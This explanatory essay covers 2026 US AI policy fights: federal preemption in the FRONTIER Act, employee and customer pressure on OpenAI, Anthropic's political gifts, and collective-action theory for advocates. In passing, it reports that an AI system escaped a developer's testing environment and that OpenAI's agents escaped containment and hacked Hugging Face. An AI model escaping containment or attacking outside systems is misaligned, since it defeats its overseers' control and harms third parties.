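Many critics of the draft praised the new version. *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, quotes Bullock calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Nathan Calvin of Encode AI thought it was meaningfully better than the draft but still had important problems. Carson was less satisfied, objecting in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would override state laws at once, while the market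 of private auditors meant to replace them would take years to build. He added that this preemption had no end date.

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December. But the terms changed again on 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers of the next Congress, when Trahan released an outline that called for floor preemption, which overrides only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

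| Proposal | State laws it would override | For how long | Federal safety duties in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws aimed specifically at AI | 10 years | Almost none |
| Discussion draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of models | 3 years | Safety plans, audits, incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in three areas | No end date, according to ARI | The same, plus emergency orders |
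| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Not yet clear | Wider incident reports, and audits of AI systems that help build new ones |

The freeze on state laws became narrower in July but apparently also permanent, though even people close to the debate disagree about whether it has a time limit. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that on 1 December the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia was still attacking a three-year provision in the bill. He may have been thinking of the June draft, since the official summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no time limit.

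### The case for one national standard

Technology companies argue that they build one product for the whole country and need one set of rules for it. At the December debate, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gave the example of states that require a website to check users' ages but restrict the personal information it can collect to do so. States might also define an AI product in different ways. A large company can pay lawyers to work through these differences, but a small one may have to leave the state. Schruers said the aim was a "harmonized national approach", not preemption for its own sake.

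According to CCIA figures reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. The association's chief economist estimated that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions.

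Other supporters fear losing to China or want to give Congress time to legislate. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) argues that a temporary freeze would let legislators write a lasting framework without locking in rules before anyone fully understands the technology.

In *Congress needs an AI framework now*, Knapp (2026) replies on behalf of the Alliance for Secure AI that states are converging on a common standard, not creating a patchwork. He has a good case on frontier safety, since Bullock finds the transparency rules of California, New York and Illinois substantially identical, and the June draft copied some of California's almost word for word. His argument is weaker for the other laws Schruers has in mind, which range from age checks to deepfakes.

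Bullock also accepts part of the argument for federal rules. Illinois will require AI companies to hire and pay the auditors who inspect them, but the law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for those auditors. Companies may therefore look for the most lenient auditor. A federal agency could license auditors and remove those who approved everything.

Floor preemption gives industry much less of what it wants, because California could still pass a tougher law that companies would have to follow alongside the federal one. Someone would also have to decide whether a state law with stricter audits but weaker incident reports counts as more protective. At the end of November, Trahan had not yet released the full text.

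### Did refusing the June deal pay?

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, argues in *The Flood* that safety groups turned down real safety gains in June because of their alliances. He describes the alliance of 2025 as very good at stopping things and hard to use for anything else. Unions and child safety groups would never accept preemption in return for rules on catastrophic risk, which is not their main concern, so safety groups that wanted to keep them as allies had to refuse. Leicht, who admits that he liked the draft, also disliked ARI's advertisements against Trahan, which ignored the draft's safety provisions, linked preemption to murders and school shootings, and in one case ended with a vigil for dead children.

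Those who refused can reply that they got better terms. The preemption was narrower within seven weeks, and within six months Trahan was proposing to leave stronger state laws alone. Even Leicht called the FRONTIER Act "a good bill" and "worth going for", in one of the comments that Trahan's office collected.

Still, the terms might have improved without the refusal. The sponsors had published the draft to get comments. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a release from Jay Obernolte's office, quotes the California Democrat Scott Peters as saying that he supported the first draft to help produce a better bill, and that this worked. So both supporters and opponents of the draft claim credit for the improvement. In the same release, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cites an AI system's escape from its developer's testing environment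 that week, which strengthened the case for reporting rules regardless of lobbying. The election is a more likely cause of the November change than any advertisement in June.

A group deciding whether to refuse should compare the expected value of each choice, which is the bill's value to the group multiplied by its chance of becoming law. Suppose the June draft was worth 100 points to a safety group and had a 5 per cent chance of passing with the group's support, giving an expected value of 5. Refusing makes sense if it leads to a bill worth 150 points with a 4 per cent chance of passing, because the expected value rises to 6. If the tougher terms drive away the Republican sponsor and cut that chance to 2 per cent, the expected value falls to 3, and the group should have accepted the June draft.

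Bullock thought the draft was worse than no law, so refusing it as written was right however likely it was to pass. His main reason was that it would block the stronger state laws he expected in 2027, 2028 and 2029. But he also thought that people who rejected it without considering it underestimated the harm of waiting. On 12 June, the administration had used export controls to stop Anthropic from offering its Fable 5 model to foreign nationals, which in practice made the model unavailable to everyone. He expects officials to keep improvising in this way if there is no law.

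The refusal in June probably did little harm, because the draft was unlikely to succeed anyway. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) notes that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, and Leicht concedes that the bill was almost certainly not going to pass. He worries more about the next politician who considers a trade, since a member of Congress who saw the advertisements against Trahan may decide to avoid the subject. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen House members and leaders from both parties, suggests that the campaign did not frighten everyone, but joining a caucus is much safer than proposing to override state laws.

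Staff emails and early drafts of the bill could show why its sponsors narrowed the preemption. If they were responding to the letters and advertisements, the refusal deserves the credit. If they had already planned to narrow it, or did so because of technical comments from people who engaged with the draft, Leicht's side has the better claim.

The next two years will be a harder test of the refusal. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, so a bill will need four Republican votes to reach 60, plus President Trump's signature. If a law with a floor and strong audits passes, refusing will look wise. If Trahan's version dies for lack of Republican support, the refusal may have improved the wording of a bill that never became law. Even then, it would have preserved any strong state laws passed by 2029 that the three-year freeze would have blocked. If states pass no such laws, it would have preserved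 very little.

A compromise may still be possible. Fiefia, a legislator who signed the letter against the June draft and wrote his own frontier safety bill, said at the December debate that states should keep regulating children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. His position is close to the trade in the FRONTIER Act. Butler would concede less, and wants any federal law to match the strongest state protections.

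### Should the safety movement broaden?

Leicht wants more safety organisations, each with different allies, so that one could bargain with pro-business moderates while another worked with unions. Others want a single, much larger movement that also campaigns on jobs, children and data centres.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for the larger movement. A protest in San Francisco in March against the race to build more powerful AI drew at most a couple of hundred people. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, existential risk came last among worries about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that Congress will write AI laws for whichever organised constituencies turn up, so safety advocates who stay away from ordinary politics will get nothing. John Sherman of the AI Risk Network, which he runs, cares most about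 extinction but thinks advocates have to "take side roads to get to the destination". On this view, a father who fears for his job and dislikes the data center behind the local school has already concluded that AI companies answer to nobody, so he is close to worrying that they will build something they can't control.

Leicht told Transformer that he fears an "omnicause", a movement that takes up everyone's complaints and drops its own. Data center bans and child safety bills can attract supporters, but they do little to prevent a catastrophe. He thinks safety advocates' main assets are their expert credibility and the public's general support for regulation, and a badly run popular movement could damage both. The Seismic poll supports both his worry and McCoy's argument. If catastrophic risk is the lowest priority for most of the coalition's members, they would drop that demand before the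 others.

Sherman's career shows how easily a group can lose its standing with experts through a popular message. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with him about two weeks after hiring him, when clips circulated of him saying the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the words and had meant only that the public would want to shut the industry down.

The events of 2026 offer some support to each side. The data center votes pressured senators over electricity bills, not AI safety, as Leicht would have predicted. But the FRONTIER Act is almost entirely about catastrophic risk, even though unions and child safety groups had been among the draft's loudest critics. The sponsors kept the audits in the bill even as these groups pressed them to leave state laws alone.

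How broad a coalition should be depends partly on what advocates want a government to do. They need votes to pass an audit requirement, and it hardly matters if a senator votes yes because she is angry about chatbots. An international agreement to pause AI development would require leaders to make large sacrifices for years. They would probably do so only if they understood why advanced AI might be uncontrollable, and allies who joined the coalition for other reasons can't explain that to them.

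Advocates can also look for policies that meet both needs. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, recommends proposals that reduce AI risk and "genuinely" serve another goal, such as preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks on power and water supplies. A rule requiring companies to report both a chatbot's harm to a child and a model's attempt to escape would qualify. She warns against promoting safety policies under false pretences. People who campaigned for lower electricity bills while privately hoping to slow AI down would be doing this, and their allies would have good reason to leave once they found out.

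## Can employees, customers and donors change policy through the AI companies?

People can influence AI policy by putting pressure on AI companies, because the companies help shape it. Their owners pay for election campaigns, and their lobbyists tell legislators which rules the companies would accept. Companies also set practices that legislators later write into law. In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a plan for testing their models for catastrophic risks, and two years later California's transparency law required the largest developers to publish such plans. An employee who persuades her company to test more carefully may therefore influence future laws.

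In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways to respond to an organisation that disappoints you. Exit means leaving, as when an employee resigns or a customer stops buying. Voice means staying and trying to change the organisation, for example by objecting at a staff meeting. The threat of exit makes voice more effective, because managers listen more carefully to people they could lose.

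But exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which gave poor service even though lorries competed with it. The customers who cared most about service switched to lorries, so the railway lost its most persistent critics, and losing their fares put little pressure on it because the state covered its losses. Similarly, if an AI company's most worried researchers resign, the people who remain to influence its decisions about releasing models will be those who worry less.

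### Why researchers have more leverage than customers

A ChatGPT Plus subscription costs $20 a month, so a customer who cancels costs OpenAI $240 a year. If losing an experienced researcher cost the company $2 million in recruitment, delays and lost knowledge, about 8,300 customers would have to cancel for a year to match that loss. The researcher may also take her skills to a competitor.

Researchers also know things that customers can't find out. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped containment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The newsletter Obsolete argues that OpenAI was fairly open about the incident because researchers are scarce, and its own staff might have turned against it if it had hidden the attack from the public. This is a guess about the company's motives, but it shows how employees could have influence without saying anything.

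Employees have the most power when they act together. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Hundreds of employees and managers threatened to quit unless he was rehired, and he returned within days (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*). They risked less than it seems, because Microsoft had publicly offered them jobs, and many owned shares that would have lost value if the company had collapsed. They were also defending Altman against a board that some safety advocates sympathised with, so employees may not always use their power to promote caution.

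The first employee to object lacks the protection of numbers. Suppose a company is willing to lose five people over a dispute. A lone objector can expect to be one of them, but if 100 people object together, each has at most a 1-in-20 chance. Everyone would therefore prefer to wait until many others have objected.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, helped make it much less risky for other former employees to speak out later. The company asked departing staff to sign a promise not to criticise it, and he refused, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After journalists revealed the practice, OpenAI dropped the demand and said it would not take back anyone's shares.

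### OpenAI's staff and the super PAC

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of Leading the Future's first backers. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group expected $50 million from Brockman and his wife, Anna, half in 2025 and half in 2026. The couple gave the first $25 million. In February the group told the *New York Times* that the rest would arrive by the end of March, but it didn't.

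In May 2026, OpenAI employees questioned Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, at a tense meeting. They pressed the company to clarify its relationship with the super PAC Leading the Future, according to an employee quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Staff were also disappointed that OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability.

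OpenAI answered publicly on 1 June. Its statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), says that the company has given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, and has no political committee funded by its employees. It describes the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future as personal and adds that no outside political group "speaks for OpenAI". It also criticises astroturfing, the practice of disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous public one.

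Several employees were pleased. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, said they could now show the statement to congressional staff. Critics thought it left out too much. Lehane had advised on setting up the super PAC, Leading the Future. In May, the head of its sister non-profit, Build American AI, had texted a Transformer reporter that OpenAI was one of four entities funding him. OpenAI and Leading the Future deny that the company gave any money. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist quoted by Obsolete, said congressional offices routinely describe Leading the Future's goals as OpenAI's.

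About ten days after the statement, Brockman wrote to staff on Slack. He said he felt terrible that the super PAC had "become so much of a distraction for people here", and that he and his wife had no plans to donate more "at this time". The message became public only when the *New York Times* reported it on 30 September.

By then some of his employees were funding the opposing side. *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026) describes the launch of a super PAC of that name on 18 June. Two Democratic operatives, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, founded it to oppose Leading the Future with money from technology workers, unions and parents. The group is separate from the pro-regulation network. The founders said they had about $5 million available and hoped to raise $15 million, but the group's official filing shows that it had received only $741,778 by the end of June.

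*OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven current employees gave more than $215,000 to this effort. Research engineer Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe gave $200,000 of that. He said his four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. Three other researchers gave $5,000 each. The seven were willing to have their names in the public record, but we can infer little from the total about how many of their colleagues agreed with them.

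The OpenAI employees gave less than 1 per cent of what the Brockmans had given Leading the Future, and their jobs probably mattered more than their money. Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the donors had an unusually clear view of what the technology can do. She also took the gifts as a sign that OpenAI's staff felt able to oppose their leaders openly. The June statement may have helped. To separate Brockman's donations from the company, OpenAI had to say that all its employees, including his critics, were free to donate as private citizens.

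### What made Brockman stop?

The best evidence for employee pressure is Brockman's explanation, which he wrote to staff, and about them, within weeks of their meeting with Lehane. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal messages and credits the employees, but it is not independent of *Obsolete*, which Lovely also writes. Brockman might also have already decided to stop for other reasons and still told employees that he was doing it for them.

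Two popular explanations for the withdrawal don't fit the dates. NDTV Profit links it to employees' anger after Bores lost his primary, but Brockman wrote his message nearly two weeks before that vote. The employees' gifts to Guardrails Alliance are also a doubtful cause, because the group launched a week after his message and the press reported the donations in July. The anger and the gifts may have made it harder for him to change his mind. He had said only that he had no plans to give "at this time", and he could have sent the money any time before November.

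The timing of the missed payment is a problem for the simplest version of the employees' story, because Leading the Future expected the second $25 million by the end of March and the meeting with Lehane did not take place until May. Brockman may have had doubts before the meeting, or he may just have been late with the payment. In a May interview, he said he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions.

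Other people were also putting pressure on him. A boycott of ChatGPT had begun over the winter, and Gizmodo notes that the Brockmans' donations drew renewed attention in the last week of May. When the withdrawal became public, Representative Greg Casar said "the pressure is working" and, according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, credited progressives with making the super PAC toxic. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which made bad publicity more damaging. The sale is expected to be among the largest ever, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

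These explanations partly overlap, because embarrassing articles about Brockman could have prompted his staff to complain. Employee pressure probably contributed to his decision, but it is unclear whether it would have been enough without the bad press.

The withdrawal had little direct effect on the election. Leading the Future finished the campaign with money unspent, so another $25 million might have made no difference.

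The employees may have achieved more on state law. In the weeks after they objected to the Illinois liability bill, OpenAI dropped its support for that bill and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315. According to Transformer, Build American AI endorsed SB 315 shortly afterwards, though only once it had passed, and Leading the Future backed New York's RAISE Act. If staff pressure caused OpenAI's change of position, it changed a large company's lobbying for almost no money. But OpenAI might instead have switched because it expected SB 315 to pass.

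Even a real victory inside a company can reassure employees more than it changes the company's behaviour. Obsolete suggests that OpenAI's statement may have been intended to have this effect. If researchers stop feeling responsible for the super PAC, they will keep working for OpenAI, while politicians still assume that Leading the Future represents the company. In October, Leading the Future was still spending on races for Congress.

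### The QuitGPT boycott

Customers had started earlier, in late January 2026, when a few dozen left-leaning activists in their teens and twenties launched QuitGPT. The campaign asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, delete the app and switch to a competitor such as Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, gives the activists' main reasons: the Brockmans had donated $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, and the immigration agency ICE used a tool based on ChatGPT to screen job applicants. So the boycott was mostly about Trump, and AI rules were a secondary concern at most.

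The number of people who took part is very uncertain.

| When | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| By 12 February | 17,000 | People who signed up on the campaign's website, according to the organisers |
| Mid-February | 700,000 | Pledges to cancel, according to the website |
| Early March | 2.5 million | People who cancelled, pledged to stop using ChatGPT, or shared news of the boycott |

The first two figures are only days apart but differ by a factor of about 40. The third includes people who only posted about the campaign, according to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). Everything PR's *Does ChatGPT Donate to Trump?* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified the organisers' numbers and that OpenAI has published no data on cancellations.

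Without such data, we can only estimate an upper limit. If all 700,000 people had been paying $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $14 million a month. If only the 17,000 did, it would have lost $340,000 a month. Many of those who pledged probably used the free version, so their departure would have cost OpenAI no subscription income and may have saved it some computing costs. The company's published user numbers don't help, because even 2.5 million departures would be less than 0.3 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered nearly 900 million in December and more than 900 million in March.

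People's motives for cancelling are as hard to measure as the number of cancellations. Alfred Stephen, a software developer in Singapore, was already annoyed by ChatGPT's coding and its rambling answers when he heard about the MAGA Inc. donation, which he called "the straw that broke the camel's back". Counting him as a political protester would ignore the fact that he might have left soon anyway. The campaign also grew sharply after 27 February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon, so a later fall in subscriptions would not show what people thought of Brockman's donations.

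Research suggests that boycotts usually influence companies more by threatening their reputation than by reducing their sales. The sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005. He found that companies were more likely to give in when the press covered a boycott heavily, especially if their reputation was already declining.

Sales can even rise after calls for a boycott. In 2020 the chief executive of Goya, an American food company, praised President Trump, and critics called for a boycott. Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu found that Goya's sales rose by about 22 per cent because Trump's supporters bought more, and that the gain disappeared within three weeks. Posts urging a boycott had far outnumbered those urging people to buy, so a campaign's popularity online is a poor guide to its effect on revenue.

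By this standard QuitGPT did well. One of its Instagram posts received more than 36 million views, the actor Mark Ruffalo promoted it, and it was still attracting coverage in June, when Caswell (2026) noted in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* that OpenAI was considering a public share offering. The campaign also asked people to do something simple, cancel one app, and told its allies at Resist and Unsubscribe that the most effective boycotts in history were narrow and easy. Brockman's complaint that the super PAC Leading the Future "keeps reflecting on the company" fits the idea that the pressure on OpenAI came from damage to its reputation. But the boycott had started over a different super PAC, MAGA Inc., and he did not mention lost customers.

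### Supporting a more careful company

Many people who left ChatGPT seem to have switched to Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had asked the Defense Department to guarantee that the military would not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government refused and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Claude then rose to the top of Apple's App Store.

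Buying from a company because it behaves better shows its competitors that good behaviour attracts customers. The customer gives up little if the two products are about equally good, so this is one of the easiest forms of collective action. But customers have few ways to check how carefully a company tests its models, so they may reward good publicity instead. Like its competitors, Anthropic builds some of the most capable models, and a new subscription helps it build the next one. Someone who wants the whole industry to slow down could reasonably refuse to buy from Anthropic or its competitors.

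Researchers face a similar choice when they decide where to work. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 after criticising OpenAI's priorities. Such moves strengthen the company that these researchers consider more careful, but they have the drawback that Hirschman described and don't settle everyone's doubts. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic, warning that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Obsolete, his message got more than 100 million views in a day.

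### Anthropic's gifts

Anthropic also uses its money to influence policy directly. In February 2026, it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, the non-profit behind the pro-regulation network (Anthropic, 2026). The company wanted the group to press for more openness from developers of the most powerful models, export controls on AI chips, and rules on AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. The group would also oppose preemption of state laws unless Congress passed stronger safeguards. Anthropic argued that time to get policy right was running out, and that "vast resources" had gone to organisations on the other side.

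Anthropic gave a second $20 million on 21 July. This time Anthropic (2026) argued that openness was no longer enough. Its Mythos model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic wanted governments to be able to check companies' safety claims, fine them, and ultimately slow or block the release of a model that posed a serious risk of catastrophe. It said one aim of the gift was to make the issue more prominent.

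The July announcement also said that Public First Action could not use either gift to influence any candidate's election. The February announcement had not mentioned this restriction, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) had described the money as help for candidates.

The restriction matters less than it seems because money is interchangeable. Suppose a group has $60 million from other donors and plans to spend half on public education and half on elections. If a company gives it $20 million for education only, the group can move $20 million of its other money to elections and still spend $30 million on education. The restriction would limit its election spending only if the gift were larger than the $30 million it had planned to spend on education.

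Anthropic's staff give without any such restriction. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists about $3.15 million in donations from six of them to the network's super PACs, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and $400,000 from Leike. Anthropic employees had also given more than $880,000 directly to campaigns by the end of March, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. The average donor gave more than $12,500, so there were at most about 70 donors.

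### Does Anthropic want rules that suit itself?

Critics say that Anthropic is promoting its own business. In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused it of spreading fear to capture regulators. The argument is plausible. Anthropic already tests its models and publishes the results, so a law requiring this would cost it less than it would cost a competitor starting from nothing. Export controls would hold back Chinese developers. A company that advertises its caution also gains when the public worries more about AI. Like the bootlegger in Yandle's story, Anthropic stands to profit from laws it supports, but such laws can still be good.

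Anthropic replies that better rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that they should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. This largely answers the complaint that it wants to burden startups, but not the complaint that large competitors would have to follow the same rules with less preparation.

The most informative evidence is whether Anthropic supports rules that would be expensive for it. It has asked for the government to have the power to block new models, which could stop its own releases, and it is hard to see why a company that cared only about profit would do that. But the request was in general terms, and no bill has yet forced Anthropic to accept the details. In 2024, when California's legislature was considering SB 1047, Anthropic asked for changes that would have reduced the state's power to act before a disaster. After lawmakers made some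 of them, it said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it did not fully endorse the bill. Either a self-interested company or a sincere one worried about clumsy rules might have done the same.

Legislators can judge a bill, such as an audit requirement, by its text, regardless of who paid for the advertisements or why. Motive matters more when legislators rely on Anthropic for facts they can't check, such as how dangerous its newest model is.

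### Depending on a regulated company for money

Anthropic's gifts ease the collective-action problem that Olson described, because one company with a large stake pays much of the cost. But the movement then depends on a company it wants the government to control.

It is hard to establish how much Public First Action depends on Anthropic. Scripps News reported that half of the group's $80 million came from the company. But the group announced that total on 30 June, three weeks before Anthropic's second gift, so the company's share was then a quarter at most. With the second gift, Anthropic has given $40 million out of at least $100 million, or no more than 40 per cent. The group's undisclosed donors could include more Anthropic staff.

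A donor of that size can influence a group without giving orders. A director who expects one company to provide a large part of next year's budget may become less willing to call its latest model reckless or to back a pause that the company opposes, perhaps without noticing. Leading the Future's change of tone on state laws may be an example from the other side of the debate, since it followed a similar change by OpenAI. But the group's largest backer, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, still disliked such laws, and Transformer describes the group as trying to please both.

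Gifts from employees are more independent, because many people decide separately and some of them disagree with their employers. But much of these employees' wealth is in their companies' shares, which may become much easier to sell if the companies go public. A boom in AI would then give the safety movement more money, while a law that seriously slowed the industry would cut its income.

Opponents can also use the source of the money against the movement, as Lasher did in his victory speech. Voters who distrust the whole industry may see little difference between one company's super PAC and another's. A safety group could limit any one company's share of its budget and publish the figure, but it would probably have less to spend. It could also support a bill that Anthropic opposes, which would show its independence more convincingly than any restriction written into a gift.

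## How can advocates get enough people and groups to contribute?

A safety group that wants to rely less on one company's money needs many smaller contributors, but each of them has a reason to leave the work to others. Advocates were complaining of a shortage of contributors before the 2026 campaign began.

The Center for AI Policy, a non-profit in Washington, closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. It had lobbied Congress for a licensing system in which independent auditors would test the most powerful AI models. Over two years it held 406 meetings with congressional staff and persuaded three offices to change draft bills. A former employee who wrote about the closure admitted that nobody really knows how much this work achieved.

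In the same account, the former employee blames the Center for part of its failure. It hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and lost two founding members in a dispute over direction. But the former employee also thought funders asked more of advocates than of researchers. A bad research project usually just wastes money, while bad lobbying can turn a whole party against the subject. Funders also knew research better. More than ten fellowships trained people for AI safety research, and none trained people for advocacy.

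Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center, counted three researchers for every advocate in US AI governance. His former colleague thought five was more realistic, and guessed that about $20 million of the $800 million spent on AI safety each year went to direct lobbying. These figures are rough, come from people who wanted to change funders' minds, and are now out of date. Public First Action alone has since raised at least $100 million, though much of that went into elections.

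Some funders and researchers argue that research has to come first. If nobody knows which rules would make AI safer, more lobbyists will only push harder for the wrong ones, and Congress rarely repeals laws. Green-Lowe replied that some rules are very likely to help, such as requiring companies to get a second opinion from an auditor, insurer or regulator before releasing a billion-dollar model. He accepted that advocacy can do harm, and thought advocates had been careless to push for President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which only one party supported and President Trump later revoked.

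The ratio can't settle this argument, because 20 lobbyists can use one good report on how to audit a model, but the same report can go unread if nobody takes it to Congress.

### Why donors wait for one another

Suppose a lobbying group needs $1 million to survive, and two foundations each think its work is worth $1.5 million. Each would pay if it knew the other would refuse, so each waits for the other to pay. If both wait too long, the group closes even though both thought it worth saving.

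When a well-informed foundation declines to fund a group, smaller donors may assume that it found something wrong, though the reason may have been legal. Gifts to a 501(c)(4) organisation are not tax-deductible in the United States, and many foundations and matching schemes can't make them. The Center's former employee estimated that this makes about 38 per cent of American giving unavailable to such organisations. If donors treat each other's decisions not to give as warnings, a decent group can fail without any of them having examined it closely.

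Donors also have to decide who deserves credit for a success. Suppose one group drafts a bill, another persuades a committee to take it up, and the bill needed both to pass. Each group can truthfully tell its donors that the law would not exist without its work, and a donor who adds up these claims will count the same law twice. If either group could have done the whole job alone, the law would have passed without the other, so a donor who pays only for proven differences would fund neither. Groups that depend on such donors have a reason to exaggerate their own part and say little about their partners'.

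### How one person can stop a crowd

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how each person can have a threshold for acting, which is the number of others who must act first.

Imagine 100 people in a square who are thinking of marching. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be marching before they join, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99 with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 sets off alone, which is enough for the second person to join, and those two are enough for the third, and so on until all 100 are marching.

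If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would march alone, because everyone else would need to see at least two people marching before joining. The crowd would shrink from 100 people to one, although only one person's willingness had changed.

Granovetter showed that variation in people's enthusiasm can matter more than the average. Suppose 100 people each have a threshold, the number of others who must be marching before they join, and these thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. If the standard deviation (a measure of how much the thresholds differ) is 12, about four people end up marching. If it is 13, nearly everybody does, because there are just enough people with low thresholds to bring in the next group. A poll would find almost no difference between the two crowds.

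An organiser with 50 keen volunteers and a million vague sympathisers may gain most from recruiting the people in between, who would come to a meeting if a few others were going. But she can't tell how many others must take part before a given person will join, and that number depends on what people are being asked to do. Someone who would sign a letter after nine others had might not risk arrest until about ten thousand others had.

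### Assurance contracts

An assurance contract lets people commit to contributing only if enough others do, so no one has to go first. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter uses one, charging backers only if a project reaches its target. But people who expect the project to fail still have no reason to sign up.

In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a remedy he called a dominant assurance contract. The organiser promises to pay a small bonus to everyone who signed if the target is missed. Suppose a campaign would be worth $100 to each of 100 people, and each signer agrees to pay $60 if at least 50 sign. The table shows what one person gains, with a $5 bonus in the last row.

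| Her choice | Too few people sign, even with her | Her signature completes the 50 | 50 others sign without her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't sign | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| Signs an ordinary assurance contract | $0 | $40 | $40 |
| Signs a dominant assurance contract | $5 | $40 | $40 |

Under the ordinary contract, if everyone expects failure, nobody signs and the contract fails. The bonus prevents this, because if everyone expected the contract to fail, they would all sign to collect the $5, and it would succeed.

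As the last column shows, someone who is sure that 50 others will sign still does better by free-riding and keeping her $60. Signing is the best choice in every case only if the contract requires all 100 people, and then one person who refuses can make it fail. The organiser also needs up to $245 in reserve in this example. In laboratory experiments by Timothy Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas, bonuses for people who contributed early made projects more likely to reach their targets. Nobody has shown that the idea works for a political movement.

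### The pledge to march in Washington

AI safety advocates have tried using a conditional pledge to recruit marchers. In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. On the book's website, readers could pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 people made the same pledge.

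The pledge's high target of 100,000 protects people from travelling across the country to stand in a tiny crowd, but it also means organisers don't learn who would join a smaller march. If only 20,000 people pledge, no march happens, even if all of them would gladly join a march of 20,000. Organisers could instead ask each person how many others she would need, then call the largest march that the answers support.

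Missing the target would therefore not prove that few people are willing to march. Getting 5,000 pledges would be impressive if 10,000 people had seen the pledge but dismal if 10 million had, so organisers should publish the number of visitors alongside the number of pledges. A closing date would also help, because if a pledge stays open for years, supporters don't know whether to buy a train ticket or try something else.

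Reaching the target would not guarantee a crowd either, because nobody can enforce a promise to march. If the organisers offered Tabarrok's bonus at $5 per person, falling one pledge short would cost them almost $500,000, and people who hated the cause could sign up for the money.

### What moves people to act

Advocates also need to know which arguments move worried people to act. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial that measured how willing 3,467 British participants were to act after reading about different harms from AI. The Lab reports in Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally* that environmental damage was the strongest of 11 arguments and human extinction the weakest.

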